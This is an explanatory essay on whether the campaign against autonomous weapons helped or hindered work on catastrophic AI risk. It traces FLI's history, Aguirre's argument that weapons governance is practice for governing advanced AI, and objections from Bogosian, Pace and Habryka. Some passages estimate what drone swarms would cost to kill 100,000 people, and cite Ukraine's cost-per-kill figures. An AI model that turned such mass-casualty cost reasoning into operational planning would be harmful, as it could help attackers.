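# Did the campaign against autonomous weapons help or hinder work on catastrophic risk from AI?

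## The two causes and the claims in dispute

The campaign against autonomous weapons is an international effort by charities, researchers and some governments to ban or restrict weapons that choose and attack their own targets. Work on catastrophic risk from AI is a separate effort by researchers, advocates and funders to stop advanced AI from causing mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Advanced AI here means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Some people have worked on both efforts, and one non-profit, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), has done so since 2015. Since at least 2017, people close to both causes have argued over whether the weapons campaign helped or hindered work on catastrophic risk.

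### Autonomous weapons and misaligned AI

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A drone steered by a distant pilot does not qualify, however advanced, because the pilot picks the target, but a cheap quadcopter that hunts for people matching a stored description does. The researchers who signed the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) used the same distinction and also excluded cruise missiles. They called for a ban on only some autonomous weapons, "offensive" ones "beyond meaningful human control". Ships already carry automated systems that shoot down incoming missiles, and Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded FLI, wrote in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020) that he knew of nobody who wanted to prohibit those.

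Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known account of the danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In one of his deliberately simplified scenarios, a factory AI with the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible converts the Earth, and then ever larger parts of the universe, into paperclips. In another, an AI with the goal of evaluating the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, turns the solar system into computing hardware. The charity evaluator GiveWell, which was then looking into new causes, retold both stories in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). It clarified that the danger in them comes from an AI skillfully pursuing a precise but badly specified goal, not from an AI misunderstanding what people want.

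A person can fear one of these risks and not the other. An autonomous weapon can do terrible harm while working exactly as its owner intends, whereas in Bostrom's scenarios nobody wants the outcome. The two worries also rest on different forecasts. GiveWell's staff thought that losing control of an AI system would seem to require a system of extremely broad scope that works as an agent, meaning that it identifies possible actions, predicts their consequences and picks whichever scores best. A quadcopter with a camera and a target list needs none of this, and the signatories of the 2015 letter thought such weapons feasible "within years, not decades". Someone who doubts that advanced AI is close, or that it will act as an agent, can therefore still be alarmed by weapons. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, a 2024 conference paper, takes roughly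 this position, arguing that weapons are the nearer problem because the case for worrying about them needs fewer assumptions about how technology will develop.

Kyle Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit, took the opposite view in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* (2017). He argued that a superintelligent system could persuade people, hack computers, use biotechnology or build its own robots, so keeping armed drones out of the world would barely hinder it. He also saw no clear case that robot weapons would raise total casualties in war.

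The two causes overlap somewhat. Aguirre thought that autonomous weapons, like advanced AI, would become harder to predict as they improved, especially when many of them interacted. GiveWell's staff described a danger that fits neither category neatly, in which a government uses very capable AI to manage its whole military strategy, destabilizing nuclear deterrence. People intend the harm, as they do with weapons, but they need advanced AI to cause it. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to GiveWell's staff and now the head of Anthropic, suggested to them that this might be among the most serious and least studied risks.

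### How FLI came to hold both causes

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, founded FLI with Aguirre and others in 2014, the year Bostrom's book came out. Volunteers ran it at first and described their focus as the risks of human-level AI. From 2 to 5 January 2015 they held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for AI researchers from universities and companies, along with economists, lawyers and ethicists. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers kept journalists out and promised that nobody's remarks would circulate without permission. The programme already mixed near and distant concerns. Staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, recalled Bostrom's talk on making superintelligence safe and another on how automation would affect employment.

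After the conference FLI published an open letter, the research-priorities letter, whose signatories recommended more research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial". A longer accompanying document listed many research topics, including loss of control over advanced AI. Within days Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, promised FLI $10 million for a grants programme. In the announcement, republished by Robohub (2015), he gave the letter as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Most of the money was for technical research on AI and the rest for fields such as economics, law and policy, according to the Cambridge-based Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2015).

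Weapons were part of this programme from the start. When FLI asked for proposals early in 2015, its list of suggested topics in law and ethics included whether some categories of autonomous weapons should be banned. More than 300 applicants asked for nearly $100 million, about ten times what Musk had given. FLI funded 37 projects. One of them, a study of how to keep AI weapons under meaningful human control, received $136,000, according to Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, or about 1.4 per cent of the gift. The sum is small, but the round was so oversubscribed that another applicant went without that money.

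Stuart Russell had the idea for the weapons letter of July 2015, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015). Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, had also voiced concerns much like Bostrom's, so the two causes had people in common as well as FLI. He and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher from Australia, announced the letter on 28 July at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires. FLI hosted the text and verified the signatures. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people among the early signatories.

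Nothing in the text concerns misalignment. The signatories warned that if one major military power pushed ahead, others would follow, and that weapons needing no rare materials would become cheap, spread everywhere and reach terrorists and dictators. They also gave a professional reason, that others might "tarnish their field" and provoke a public backlash against AI. A researcher could sign purely to protect the reputation of AI, so a signature does not show that the signer had any opinion about superintelligence.

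### Effective altruism and its test for causes

Much of the later argument took place among adherents of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and which became a major source of funding for AI safety. Its members commonly judge a cause by its importance (how much is at stake), tractability (how far extra effort would improve matters) and neglectedness (how little effort it already gets). They consider neglectedness because they reason that the first people to work on a problem usually achieve more than those who join when many others are already working on it.

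The test ranks causes against each other, so a worthy cause can still lose out because the same money or person would do more elsewhere. In 2015 misalignment was extremely neglected. According to GiveWell, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studied the problem mathematically, took in about $1.24 million in 2014, and the Future of Humanity Institute had a budget of about $1 million in 2013. Musk's gift was more than four times the two combined. In a field that small, moving a few people or a modest grant could make a difference, which helps explain why people argued so earnestly over one non-profit's priorities.

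Aguirre wrote his 2020 essay because he had a strong impression that parts of the movement were sceptical of the weapons issue, and he answered them by their own criteria. He argued that the stakes included war between major powers, that negotiations existed, though they were struggling, while few companies yet had much to lose from a treaty, and that only a small number of organisations worked intensively on the subject. Bogosian had already doubted that the weapons were bad on balance, and thought that activism would probably fail wherever a weapon mattered to national security.

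### Six claims, and what each would lead one to observe

Supporters and critics of the campaign make six distinct claims, which often arrive tangled together.

Aguirre's main claim, the practice-case argument, is that governing autonomous weapons provides both practice and a precedent for governing advanced AI. He reasoned that both involve militaries, rival states and secrecy, and that institutions able to cope with these take time to build.

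Supporters also say the issue won researchers over by giving those who found superintelligence far-fetched a concrete reason to care about where AI was heading. Aguirre said something close to this when he hoped that the caution people learn from weapons "could bleed into" their thinking about powerful AI. GiveWell's staff could not tell whether the people who signed the January research letter meant to endorse the worry about losing control of advanced AI. That doubt applies at least as much here, since the January letter came with a document that mentioned the worry.

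Another claim is that some autonomous weapons are themselves a catastrophic risk. Peter Asaro, a philosopher active in the campaign, made this claim in the title of a *Scientific American* article published days after the July letter, *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2015). If he is right, money spent opposing such weapons may still be taken from work on misalignment, but it still goes toward preventing catastrophe.

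The simplest criticism of the campaign is that it took money and staff that would otherwise have gone to work on misalignment. In 2017, Bogosian objected to the "nontrivial effort" that FLI was already putting into arguing against the weapons.

Other critics worry about where public attention goes. Alexey Turchin reports in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* that some viewers of *Slaughterbots*, FLI's short 2017 film about swarms of tiny assassin drones, called it a distraction from what they saw as the real risk, AI systems that improve themselves without limit. A related fear is that the public will come to picture misalignment as robots with guns. The 2024 conference paper makes the opposite complaint, that superintelligence has lately drawn attention away from weapons. Both complaints assume a fixed amount of public concern, and they cannot both be true of the same audience at the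 same time.

The last complaint is about goodwill and trust. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of Aguirre's essay (LessWrong is a forum where many AI safety researchers write), one reader feared that a weapons treaty would achieve little and would "spend all the goodwill" that countries and companies had for regulating AI globally. Another thought that exaggerating about weapons would make people less likely to believe the same advocates about misalignment. Aguirre had also heard that the campaign antagonised the US military and government, so its supporters lost influence over other matters. He considered this argument "terribly misguided". Zach Freitas-Groff, in *Does AI Safety (and the Effective Altruist Technocracy) Need More of a Grassroots?* (2017), worried about the consequences if the UN rejected a ban or settled for a weak one.

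| Claim | What one would expect to observe if it were true |
|---|---|
| Weapons were a first test of governing AI | States agree limits on weapons, or the people, texts and institutions from the weapons talks reappear in negotiations on advanced AI |
| The issue won researchers over | Researchers who first engaged through weapons later work on misalignment or speak up about it, more often than similar colleagues who did not |
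| Weapons are a catastrophic risk themselves | One operator can kill ever more people at falling cost, or clashes between autonomous systems push states towards major war |
| The campaign took money and staff | Donors or employees switch from misalignment to weapons, or the same budget grows for one as it shrinks for the other |
| The campaign took attention or confused people | People who see material on weapons become less concerned about misalignment, or describe it as a problem of armed robots |
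| The campaign spent goodwill and trust | Officials, officers or companies who clashed with campaigners over weapons become less willing to deal with them on advanced AI |

Several of these claims could be true together. A weapons campaign might train diplomats and also irritate the Pentagon, and whether it helped overall would then depend on the size of each effect. Some of the claims also have weaker forms that are harder to refute. For instance, diplomats who fail to agree on a treaty may still learn how to discuss AI with their rivals, so the absence of a treaty weakens the practice-case argument but doesn't refute it.

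### Why the counterfactual is hard to establish

Saying that the weapons campaign helped or hindered means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. That comparison is hard to make because much else happened to AI safety in the same few years. Machine learning was advancing rapidly, chiefly through deep learning, the method of training large layered networks on data, and that alone gave people a reason to take advanced AI more seriously. The wiki *Timeline of AI safety* places Bostrom's book, the founding of FLI and new warnings from Musk and Stephen Hawking all in 2014. OpenAI followed in 2015, with safety as part of its founders' stated purpose. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of GiveWell, made AI safety a focus area in 2016, and in 2017 it granted $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Concern about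 misalignment would very probably have risen after July 2015 even without the weapons letter, so the rise by itself is poor evidence that the letter helped. It also does not show that the letter did no harm, because concern might have risen faster without it.

Even for a single funder such as GiveWell, one cannot say how much of its interest in AI risk came from Bostrom's book, how much from the Puerto Rico conference and how much from seeing a large donor move first. Its staff had discussed AI risk informally for years. They paused their investigation when they heard about the conference, attended it, and then read the research letter and the research priorities. In August 2015 they recommended Bostrom's book to their readers and listed Musk's gift as the main new money in the field. They did not list the weapons letter among their sources, and the order of events makes it an unlikely cause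 of their initial interest. It is also unlikely to have caused Musk's gift, which came six months before the letter.

Some people were always likely to worry about both problems. Russell had voiced his concern about misaligned AI by early 2014, well before he proposed the weapons letter. If people who sign letters about weapons also care about misalignment, a general unease about AI may explain both concerns, even if neither cause recruited supporters for the other.

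The answer also depends on whether one imagines a world without FLI or a world without the whole campaign. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, welcomed the July letter as an addition to a movement that was already growing fast, and states had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where they decide by consensus. Without FLI, the campaign and the talks would still have happened, but with fewer famous computer scientists attached. Whether FLI spent its effort well is a narrower question than whether the whole campaign changed the prospects for governing advanced AI, and evidence on one may be of little use in answering the other. Experimenters can estimate the effect on public attention by showing material on weapons to a randomly chosen group and comparing its members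 with everyone else, but they cannot do this for a decade of diplomacy.

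## The argument that governing autonomous weapons is practice for governing advanced AI

Anthony Aguirre gave the fullest version of the practice argument in a November 2020 essay for people who worried about advanced AI but thought autonomous weapons mattered little. He also argued separately, with estimates of deaths and costs, that the weapons are themselves a catastrophic danger, but a reader can reject that claim and still accept the practice argument.

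### Seven parallels and an easy win

Aguirre listed seven parallels between autonomous weapons and advanced AI:

- Rivals are naturally drawn into a race, and the race is dangerous.
- Armed forces may get involved in advanced AI, and will certainly get involved in weapons.
- National governments will probably take a hand in advanced AI, and will certainly do so in weapons.
- Developers of either are likely to keep secrets, and some information about both is dangerous to publish.
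- Both raise serious questions of ethics and responsibility, perhaps more plainly in the case of weapons.
- People may fail to predict or control either one.
- Early versions endanger people because they work badly, and later versions because they work well.

Aguirre's political argument rests on the parallels about races, armed forces, governments and secrecy. He described arms races as very easy to lose and very hard to win. A state loses if it fails to compete or if competition leaves both sides in more danger. Developers of advanced AI face similar pressure, because a company or country that thinks second place would be a catastrophe will neglect safety to come first. Aguirre thought that if the great powers avoided a race in weapons, they would set a powerful precedent for avoiding one in AI generally.

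Aguirre thought weapons were the "easiest possible opportunity for a 'win'" among military powers because hardly anyone wanted them. When FLI polled leading AI researchers on the Asilomar Principles for AI, the one against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons scored highest. In one public survey 61 per cent of respondents opposed the weapons and 22 per cent supported them, and in a later European poll 73 per cent wanted a treaty. Aguirre acknowledged that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had commissioned both surveys, and he assumed that most people understood the subject poorly. He also saw no strong lobby on the other side, since arms manufacturers could sell defences against the prohibited weapons instead. A commenter pointed out that a treaty would shrink the market for those defences too. Aguirre agreed that it probably would, but replied that the manufacturers would lose possible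 future sales, not present ones.

Aguirre accepted that institutions for governing advanced AI might grow out of the work on civilian AI already under way at the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries), international standards bodies and the EU. But he objected that these bodies deliberately leave out military matters because that makes agreement easier. In the race he most feared, governments would be competing over national interest and military power, and people who had negotiated only about civilian AI would have no experience of that.

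The remaining parallels concern how the machines behave. It is far easier to build a weapon that kills enemies than one that also obeys the law of war, and Aguirre suspected that lawful judgement in battle might require AI as capable as a person. He also described a dilemma about orders. A weapon that can refuse an illegal order may also resist legitimate ones, but one that cannot refuse removes the check that a soldier's conscience sometimes provides. When weapons fight each other, a commander wants to be able to predict what his drones will do, but an enemy who can also predict this can exploit them, so each side has a reason to make its systems less predictable and too fast for people to supervise.

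Aguirre suggested that researchers study whether a system can be both predictable and resistant to attack, since the answer might matter in a world of many competing AI systems. One commenter thought the answer was already clear from computer security, where specialists treat any behaviour they don't understand as a likely way in for an attacker. A safety researcher who found the essay fairly persuasive said it would not affect their work, because they were already trying to make AI systems do what people intend. That seems right, since researchers can study these problems without a treaty. The technical parallels therefore add little to the case for campaigning for one, which has to rest on the political parallels.

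### When FLI began to give this reason

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and its allies gave other reasons for a ban. FLI's open letter cited the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, space-based nuclear weapons and blinding lasers as evidence that scientists had backed such bans before, but it did not present a ban on autonomous weapons as a precedent for anything later. Toby Walsh, announcing the letter in The Conversation (*Open letter*, 2015), wanted to prevent "a new era of warfare". According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Max Tegmark told a reporter that the experts building the technology wanted nothing to do with such weapons. In *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons*, Russell, Tegmark and Walsh stressed the threat from cheap micro-robots that could kill thousands of people anonymously.

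The reasons were much the same two years later. In August 2017 founders and heads of about 100 AI and robotics companies warned the UN of a "third revolution in warfare", according to Future of Life Institute's *FLI August 2017 Newsletter* (2017). Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* came out the same month, and its passage on weapons is reproduced in Gizmodo's *Why Banning Killer AI Is Easier Said Than Done*. The passage discusses faulty systems, cheap assassination and two Cold War crises in which a Soviet officer's doubts may have prevented nuclear war, but does not mention practice for advanced AI. FLI then organised a pledge by AI leaders not to build such weapons. The pledge rested on the view that killing by machine without human oversight is inherently immoral, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Leaders Who Pledged Not To Build Autonomous Killing Machines* (2018).

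An early form of the practice-case argument appeared in April 2019, when FLI listed nineteen arguments for a ban, in no particular order, on the page for its podcast episode *Why Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons?* The first was the question of how the AI community could agree on other "sticky ethical issues" if it could not even agree that algorithms should not decide to kill. This version was about the ethics of researchers rather than the institutions of states. In March 2020 Lucas Perry, the host of FLI's podcast, extended the question to the whole world community and called weapons governance "a possibly critical first step" in international cooperation on AI, in Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020). Emilia Javorsky of FLI had helped him write the episode's questions, and eight months later Aguirre thanked her for her comments on his essay. FLI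 was still using the argument in February 2021, when it listed weapons governance "as norm setting for global AI issues" among the topics of Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021).

On this evidence, FLI began making the argument publicly about four years after the 2015 letter. Its founders may have had it in mind earlier without saying so, since they cared about both issues from the start and talk of a rehearsal for superintelligence would have puzzled most of the diplomats, journalists and AI researchers they were addressing. The argument could be correct even if FLI came to it late. But nothing in the record suggests that FLI designed the campaign as practice, and a demand chosen to stop autonomous weapons would not necessarily give negotiators the most useful experience for governing advanced AI.

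### Whether armies will matter

Aguirre's argument works only if governments and armed forces play a large part in advanced AI. Ben Pace, who helped run the LessWrong forum, doubted this in a reply to the essay. He saw at least a 30 per cent chance that the first sufficiently powerful system would come from an attempt to automate science and engineering or to sell profitable services. He did not think treaties about warfare were an obvious tool for dealing with that possibility.

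Aguirre conceded it was quite possible that advanced AI would develop in the private sector, with governments in a minor role. In that case, he said, weapons diplomacy would matter less and work at bodies like the OECD would matter much more. He defended the weapons work as preparation for one of several scenarios, since nobody knew which would come about. His essay had made a stronger claim, that civilian institutions could not supply the practice that the worst cases would demand.

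Companies built the leading general-purpose AI systems of the next few years. This supports Pace's view but does not settle the argument, because governments can regulate those companies, buy from them or take them over, and rival governments may then have to bargain with each other about the results. Still, doubts that bargaining among military powers will be central should reduce the value of the practice proportionally. Someone who expects it to be central in half of the plausible futures should value the practice at roughly half of what Aguirre's essay suggests, and at less if the practice is poor.

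### Whether a ban is the right rehearsal

Kyle Bogosian, who had defended AI weapons in earlier posts, accepted the idea of practice but used it to argue against a ban. In a comment on Aguirre's essay, he said that people who care about advanced AI want to prepare for developing it safely, not to ban it. In his view, if states banned all autonomous weapons, engineers and officers would lose the chance to work out how machines should handle hard moral choices, which more advanced systems will almost certainly face anyway. He noted that Aguirre, unlike some campaigners, wanted to prohibit only certain classes of weapon, and was unsure whether that would help or harm.

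Aguirre could not see what militaries would be giving up. He had in mind diplomatic practice, in which rival powers agree on which decisions people may hand over to machines and then enforce the agreement. Engineers could still learn from non-lethal systems and from defences. Bogosian's premise is also weaker now. In 2025 FLI called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, and banning one class of AI weapon is quite relevant practice for anyone who shares that aim. Bogosian's objection still has force for those who want advanced AI built carefully under common safety standards.

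Bogosian also asked what anyone had learned from the Ottawa Treaty, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, that would help with advanced AI, and admitted that he did not know. A landmine goes off without a human decision, so on a strict reading the treaty already bans one crude autonomous weapon. Aguirre replied that landmines were the wrong analogy and that the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty against developing and stockpiling germ weapons, was a better one. He said the world had learned something from it about governing dangerous technology, and he thought the convention had made the world more stable and given the biotechnology industry a better reputation than it would otherwise have had.

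The convention is an awkward model, however, because it has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining. Negotiators on advanced AI could learn from it that rivals can agree on a norm, but that a norm without checks may fail unnoticed.

The history of landmines may be more instructive than either man allowed. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, described it on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. States could lawfully lay mines if they marked the minefields and recorded where they were, but many scattered mines from the air. Campaigners concluded that armies would not follow complicated rules in wartime and pushed for a complete ban. This should discourage anyone who hopes that AI developers will follow elaborate safety procedures during a race. Scharre also noted that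 landmine campaigners could hold up a mine and show what it did to people, whereas people arguing about autonomous weapons often picture different machines, from "a Roomba with a gun on it" to the Terminator. Autonomous weapons resemble advanced AI in this respect, because negotiators have to agree on limits for something they cannot yet inspect. This supports Aguirre's argument, though he did not make the point himself.

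Bogosian's strongest objection was to the claim of an easy win. He expected agreement to come more easily on civilian AI, supercomputing or internet connectivity. He wrote that AI weapons might look easier to agree on than other military subjects for now, but that this would change "in proportion to their battlefield utility". Aguirre answered that if the civilian subjects are easier, it may be because little depends on them, and that the point was to show that agreement was possible on something that matters to armed forces.

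The same reasoning weakens Aguirre's own proposal. He wanted states to begin with weapons that offer "relatively little real military advantage to major powers", such as swarms of tiny assassin drones. Great powers might well give those up, but they would learn little from it about giving up something they badly want, which an agreement on advanced AI would probably require. Renouncing weapons they did want would be far better practice, but it would no longer be an easy win. The argument works fully only if some class of weapon is valuable enough for restraint to mean something, but not so valuable that states would refuse to give it up. In Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre has since raised the practical question of whether the United States, Russia and China have any room for agreement on military AI.

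Another commenter asked how a precedent would restrain anyone. People often model arms races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer that neither armed, yet each does better by arming, whatever the other does. Both sides can understand this and still arm, so recognising a common interest is not enough. They also need a mechanism, such as inspection, that makes restraint safe. Aguirre apologised for writing unclearly and did not defend the stronger reading. A further reader suspected that states could hide work on autonomous weapons more easily than work on chemical or nuclear ones. If so, negotiators on weapons would face much the same difficulty as negotiators on advanced AI, because in both cases the dangerous part is largely software. Solving that problem would be very useful practice, though difficult.

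Aguirre and Bogosian also disagreed about how campaigners can reach an agreement. Aguirre believed that people must see a weapon as shameful before states will renounce it together. Bogosian objected that the debate takes place mainly in the United States and other liberal democracies, so the shame would fall mostly on those countries, and that a government that has ruled out a weapon in advance has nothing to threaten with in negotiations. People who urge one country's AI companies to slow down first will meet the same objection.

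### Finite goodwill or growing precedent

Pace also worried that a weapons treaty would achieve little and use up goodwill needed for more important rules. A requirement to keep a person "in the loop" might be met by a man in an office who presses a confirm button every time without understanding what the system's output was based on. Pace thought campaigners should have written a workable proposal before campaigning.

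Aguirre doubted that the supply of goodwill is fixed. He expected each agreement to create precedents and mechanisms that make the next one easier, though he allowed that treaties might be more like lawmaking, where a party has limited political capital. He said a sensible treaty on powerful AI was clearly more important than one on autonomous weapons, but he really doubted that anyone had to choose between them.

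Pace and Aguirre disagree partly because they had different people in mind. Pace meant goodwill between regulators and the people they regulate. If officials impose a costly and pointless rule on military machine learning, AI companies will expect more of the same and treat the next regulator as an enemy. Aguirre was thinking of states that get used to making agreements with each other. Both could be right, since diplomats could become more practised while companies become more hostile.

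How hostile the companies become depends on what a treaty requires of them. Aguirre compared it to an arms control agreement, under which armed forces promise not to make or buy a weapon, and he thought the burden on industry would be slight. A commenter pointed out that university researchers, agricultural drone firms and Amazon all develop the navigation software that an autonomous weapon needs, probably better than defence contractors do. Any government that wanted a real technical barrier would have to control civilian work, which the commenter thought politically impossible. Aguirre accepted that determined people would get hold of such weapons and said the main aim was to prevent an open arms race among major powers. A treaty with that aim would place little burden on AI companies and so lose little of their goodwill. It would also give governments little of the practice at regulating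 companies that they would need in the future Pace described.

Oliver Habryka, who led the team behind LessWrong, objected more broadly. He argued that laws have to be simple and hard to evade, so no good law exists for many problems, and autonomous weapons might well be one of them. He thought FLI wrote as though good legislation obviously existed, and its viral videos and strong rhetoric gave him no confidence that its staff had seriously considered how regulation might backfire. The idea of a test case was less attractive to him because the same people work on both issues, so officials who see them back a bad rule on weapons will trust them less on misalignment.

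Aguirre replied that the US military will have some policy on autonomous weapons whatever campaigners do, and that some of the better options, such as forgoing autonomous weapons of mass destruction, make much less sense for one country without an international agreement. He also thought that the worst outcomes without rules are extremely bad, while a well-built agreement does mild harm at most. He cited the Biological Weapons Convention again, along with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

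Habryka disputed that the space treaty was a success. When he looked into it some years earlier, the legal experts he spoke to found it so ambiguous and weakly binding that none expected it to last, and he believed it had made private property on asteroids or the Moon nearly impossible. Another commenter replied that later governments were to blame for not updating the treaty, and that one should ask what would have happened if the Cold War powers had failed to agree in 1967. Habryka thought it entirely predictable that governments leave old laws in place, so people who propose a law are also responsible if it isn't updated.

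Habryka's inference about trust is plausible, but it depends on how bad a particular weapons rule would be, and the two sides had no draft treaty to assess. Aguirre's outline was to prohibit a few well-defined classes of weapon, then agree rules on proliferation, tracking, attribution and human control for the rest. He thought lesser measures would do little to reduce the dangers. This is a problem for his side, because weak measures are the easiest for states to agree on, and Pace and Habryka feared that a weak treaty would lose the most trust for the least benefit.

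### The American military

In his essay, Aguirre rejected the complaint that the campaign antagonises the US military and so reduces campaigners' influence. He believed that limits on the weapons would serve American security, and that officials risked missing this because they heard too little from AI experts. He also noted that neither the government nor the military holds a single opinion.

Only the point about many opinions answers the worry. Officials can resent a campaign that would benefit them, and campaigners' influence depends on how officials see the campaign. Because these institutions are varied, campaigners could lose influence with one office and keep it with another. They are unlikely to lose all influence, but they might still lose it with the offices that matter for advanced AI.

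Scharre's conduct is a small piece of evidence. He led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, according to 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice. He disagreed with Stuart Russell about how dangerous small anti-personnel drones would be, because he expected societies to find countermeasures and ways to limit their spread. He still had a long, friendly discussion of the subject on FLI's podcast. But he had left the Pentagon by then, so this is weak evidence about officials still in post.

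### Scharre on the value of the process

Near the end of that podcast, Perry asked Scharre whether rules on autonomous weapons matter for misalignment. Scharre gave a qualified yes, saying it is logical for anyone already worried about more advanced AI to see some value in countries agreeing on limits now, "even if the specific rules don't really matter that much". He thought the stakes with autonomous weapons themselves might be big but were "certainly not existential", unless someone built autonomy into nuclear launch decisions, which he called "basically nuts".

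He expected the benefit to come from governments, scientists, armed forces and campaigners building up what he called "institutional muscle memory" and learning whom to call the next time. His example was the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which grew out of the people and relationships behind the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. This also answers Bogosian's question about the Ottawa Treaty in a way that Aguirre's reply did not. Whatever the treaty taught about technology, it produced campaigners who knew how to work together and then campaigned against another weapon.

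Scharre's example has limits, because the landmine campaigners moved from one humanitarian weapons issue to another, using similar arguments and appealing to many of the same governments. Advanced AI would bring in companies, computer scientists and security agencies that had no part in the landmine campaign, and it is less clear that the old relationships would be useful. Scharre also said that the question rarely came up in the Washington policy world, where people did not tend to think about existential risk from AI. Many people working on autonomous weapons in 2020 may therefore not have known that their work could be practice for governing advanced AI.

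His version of the argument is easier to defend than Aguirre's because it doesn't need a treaty, an easy win or a close resemblance between the two technologies. But the benefit would also be smaller. If it comes from people getting to know each other, other talks on AI could provide some of it, and weapons talks have an advantage only to the extent that they bring in soldiers and diplomats who would otherwise stay away.

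### What argument alone cannot settle

Several of these disputes are about checkable facts, such as whether great powers have given up any AI weapon they valued. It is harder to establish whether FLI's staff would have achieved more by working on civilian AI during those years.

Habryka and Aguirre also disagree about how much proof campaigners need before they ask for a new law. Habryka believes that most regulation does more harm than good, so he puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes more of it. Aguirre thinks that governments and markets will settle the matter in any case, so he asks only whether a particular proposal is better than the likely alternative. Evidence from one campaign will not change this disagreement much, and they could read the same treaty and negotiating record and still disagree about whether FLI was right to push for the treaty.

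Whether agreements lead to further agreements is a factual question, but the participants argued it with examples that suited them. Aguirre chose biological weapons and outer space, Pace chose the US drug regulator and the boards that review research ethics, and Bogosian chose landmines. These examples show that an effect can happen, but not how often it does. Nobody in the exchange attempted a fairer test, which would take every arms control negotiation of the past century, including the failures, and compare how the same states fared in their next negotiation on a related subject.

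## The argument that autonomous weapons are a catastrophic risk in themselves

Someone who rejects the practice-case argument can still support the weapons campaign for the simpler reason that the weapons themselves might cause a catastrophe. If so, FLI added a danger to the catastrophic risk agenda by campaigning against them, and critics would have to show that this danger was smaller than misalignment or harder to reduce. Anthony Aguirre thought the catastrophe could be mass killing with cheap drones, or a war between nuclear powers that autonomous weapons started or made worse.

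### What it would cost to kill 100,000 people

In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Aguirre classed some small anti-personnel drones as weapons of mass destruction. With guns, tanks and aircraft, deaths rise roughly in step with the number of people doing the killing. In his view, a weapon of mass destruction differs because one person can use it to kill many others without an army's support. Drones that find their own targets would meet this definition once one operator could launch thousands of them.

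He thought that a tiny drone with a bullet and the working parts of a smartphone might cost $100 in mass production. If half the drones succeed, each death takes two of them, or $200. He doubled this to $400 to cover delivery. Killing 100,000 people would therefore take 200,000 drones and $40 million. He compared this with an estimate that a 100-kiloton nuclear strike on downtown San Francisco would kill 200,000 people. He argued that the drones would be about as cost-effective as the warhead and far cheaper to develop.

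In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) compared his $40 million figure with estimates for nuclear weapons. A North Korean warhead may cost between $18 million and $53 million, and an American B61 gravity bomb about $4.9 million. They concluded that swarms might be somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, but easier to obtain, because their makers may not need closely controlled materials such as plutonium.

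Aguirre also worried that people would be more willing to use drones than nuclear weapons. Drones are safe to move and easy to hide, and they leave buildings standing, so attackers can take over a city afterwards. Attackers can also pick out victims by uniform, language or ethnic group, which Aguirre feared would help them justify the killing to themselves. A weapon that kills fewer people per attack than a nuclear bomb could still kill more overall if it were used more often.

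Kyle Bogosian, replying under the essay, doubted that such an attack would work. He said that $100 micro-drones had a range of about 100 metres, and that consumer drones with a range of one to eight kilometres cost several hundred or several thousand dollars, without a weapon or a computer to choose targets. At 20 kilometres an hour, drones from a single shipping container would take half an hour to reach people ten kilometres away, and the first explosions would raise the alarm well before that. Most people in a city are inside a building or vehicle at any given time, and the rest could take shelter until the batteries ran out. An attacker could launch from many places at once, but would then struggle to time the attack, especially if defenders jammed the radio signals.

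Bogosian also thought that building hundreds of thousands of autonomous drones was too big an industrial project for a terrorist group. Aguirre mostly agreed, and said the greater danger was that smaller states would make or buy the weapons, which might then pass to others. But he objected that Bogosian had assumed little progress in methods of attack while expecting cities to build layers of defence. Having to build those defences, he said, would itself be a heavy burden. Bogosian replied that anyone who imagines better attacks should also imagine better defences.

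### Evidence from Ukraine

Matt Lerner, head of research at the charity adviser Founders Pledge, wrote in *What happens when war gets automated?* that Ukraine's drones had almost reached Aguirre's $400, since they could evidently kill a Russian soldier for around $1,000. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, told The Economist that each death cost $878, according to *Ukraine is already "attriting" Russian army faster than it is replenished*, and later told Reuters that the figure was about $918, according to Слово и дело's *Командующий СБС раскрыл стоимость ликвидации одного российского оккупанта* (2026).

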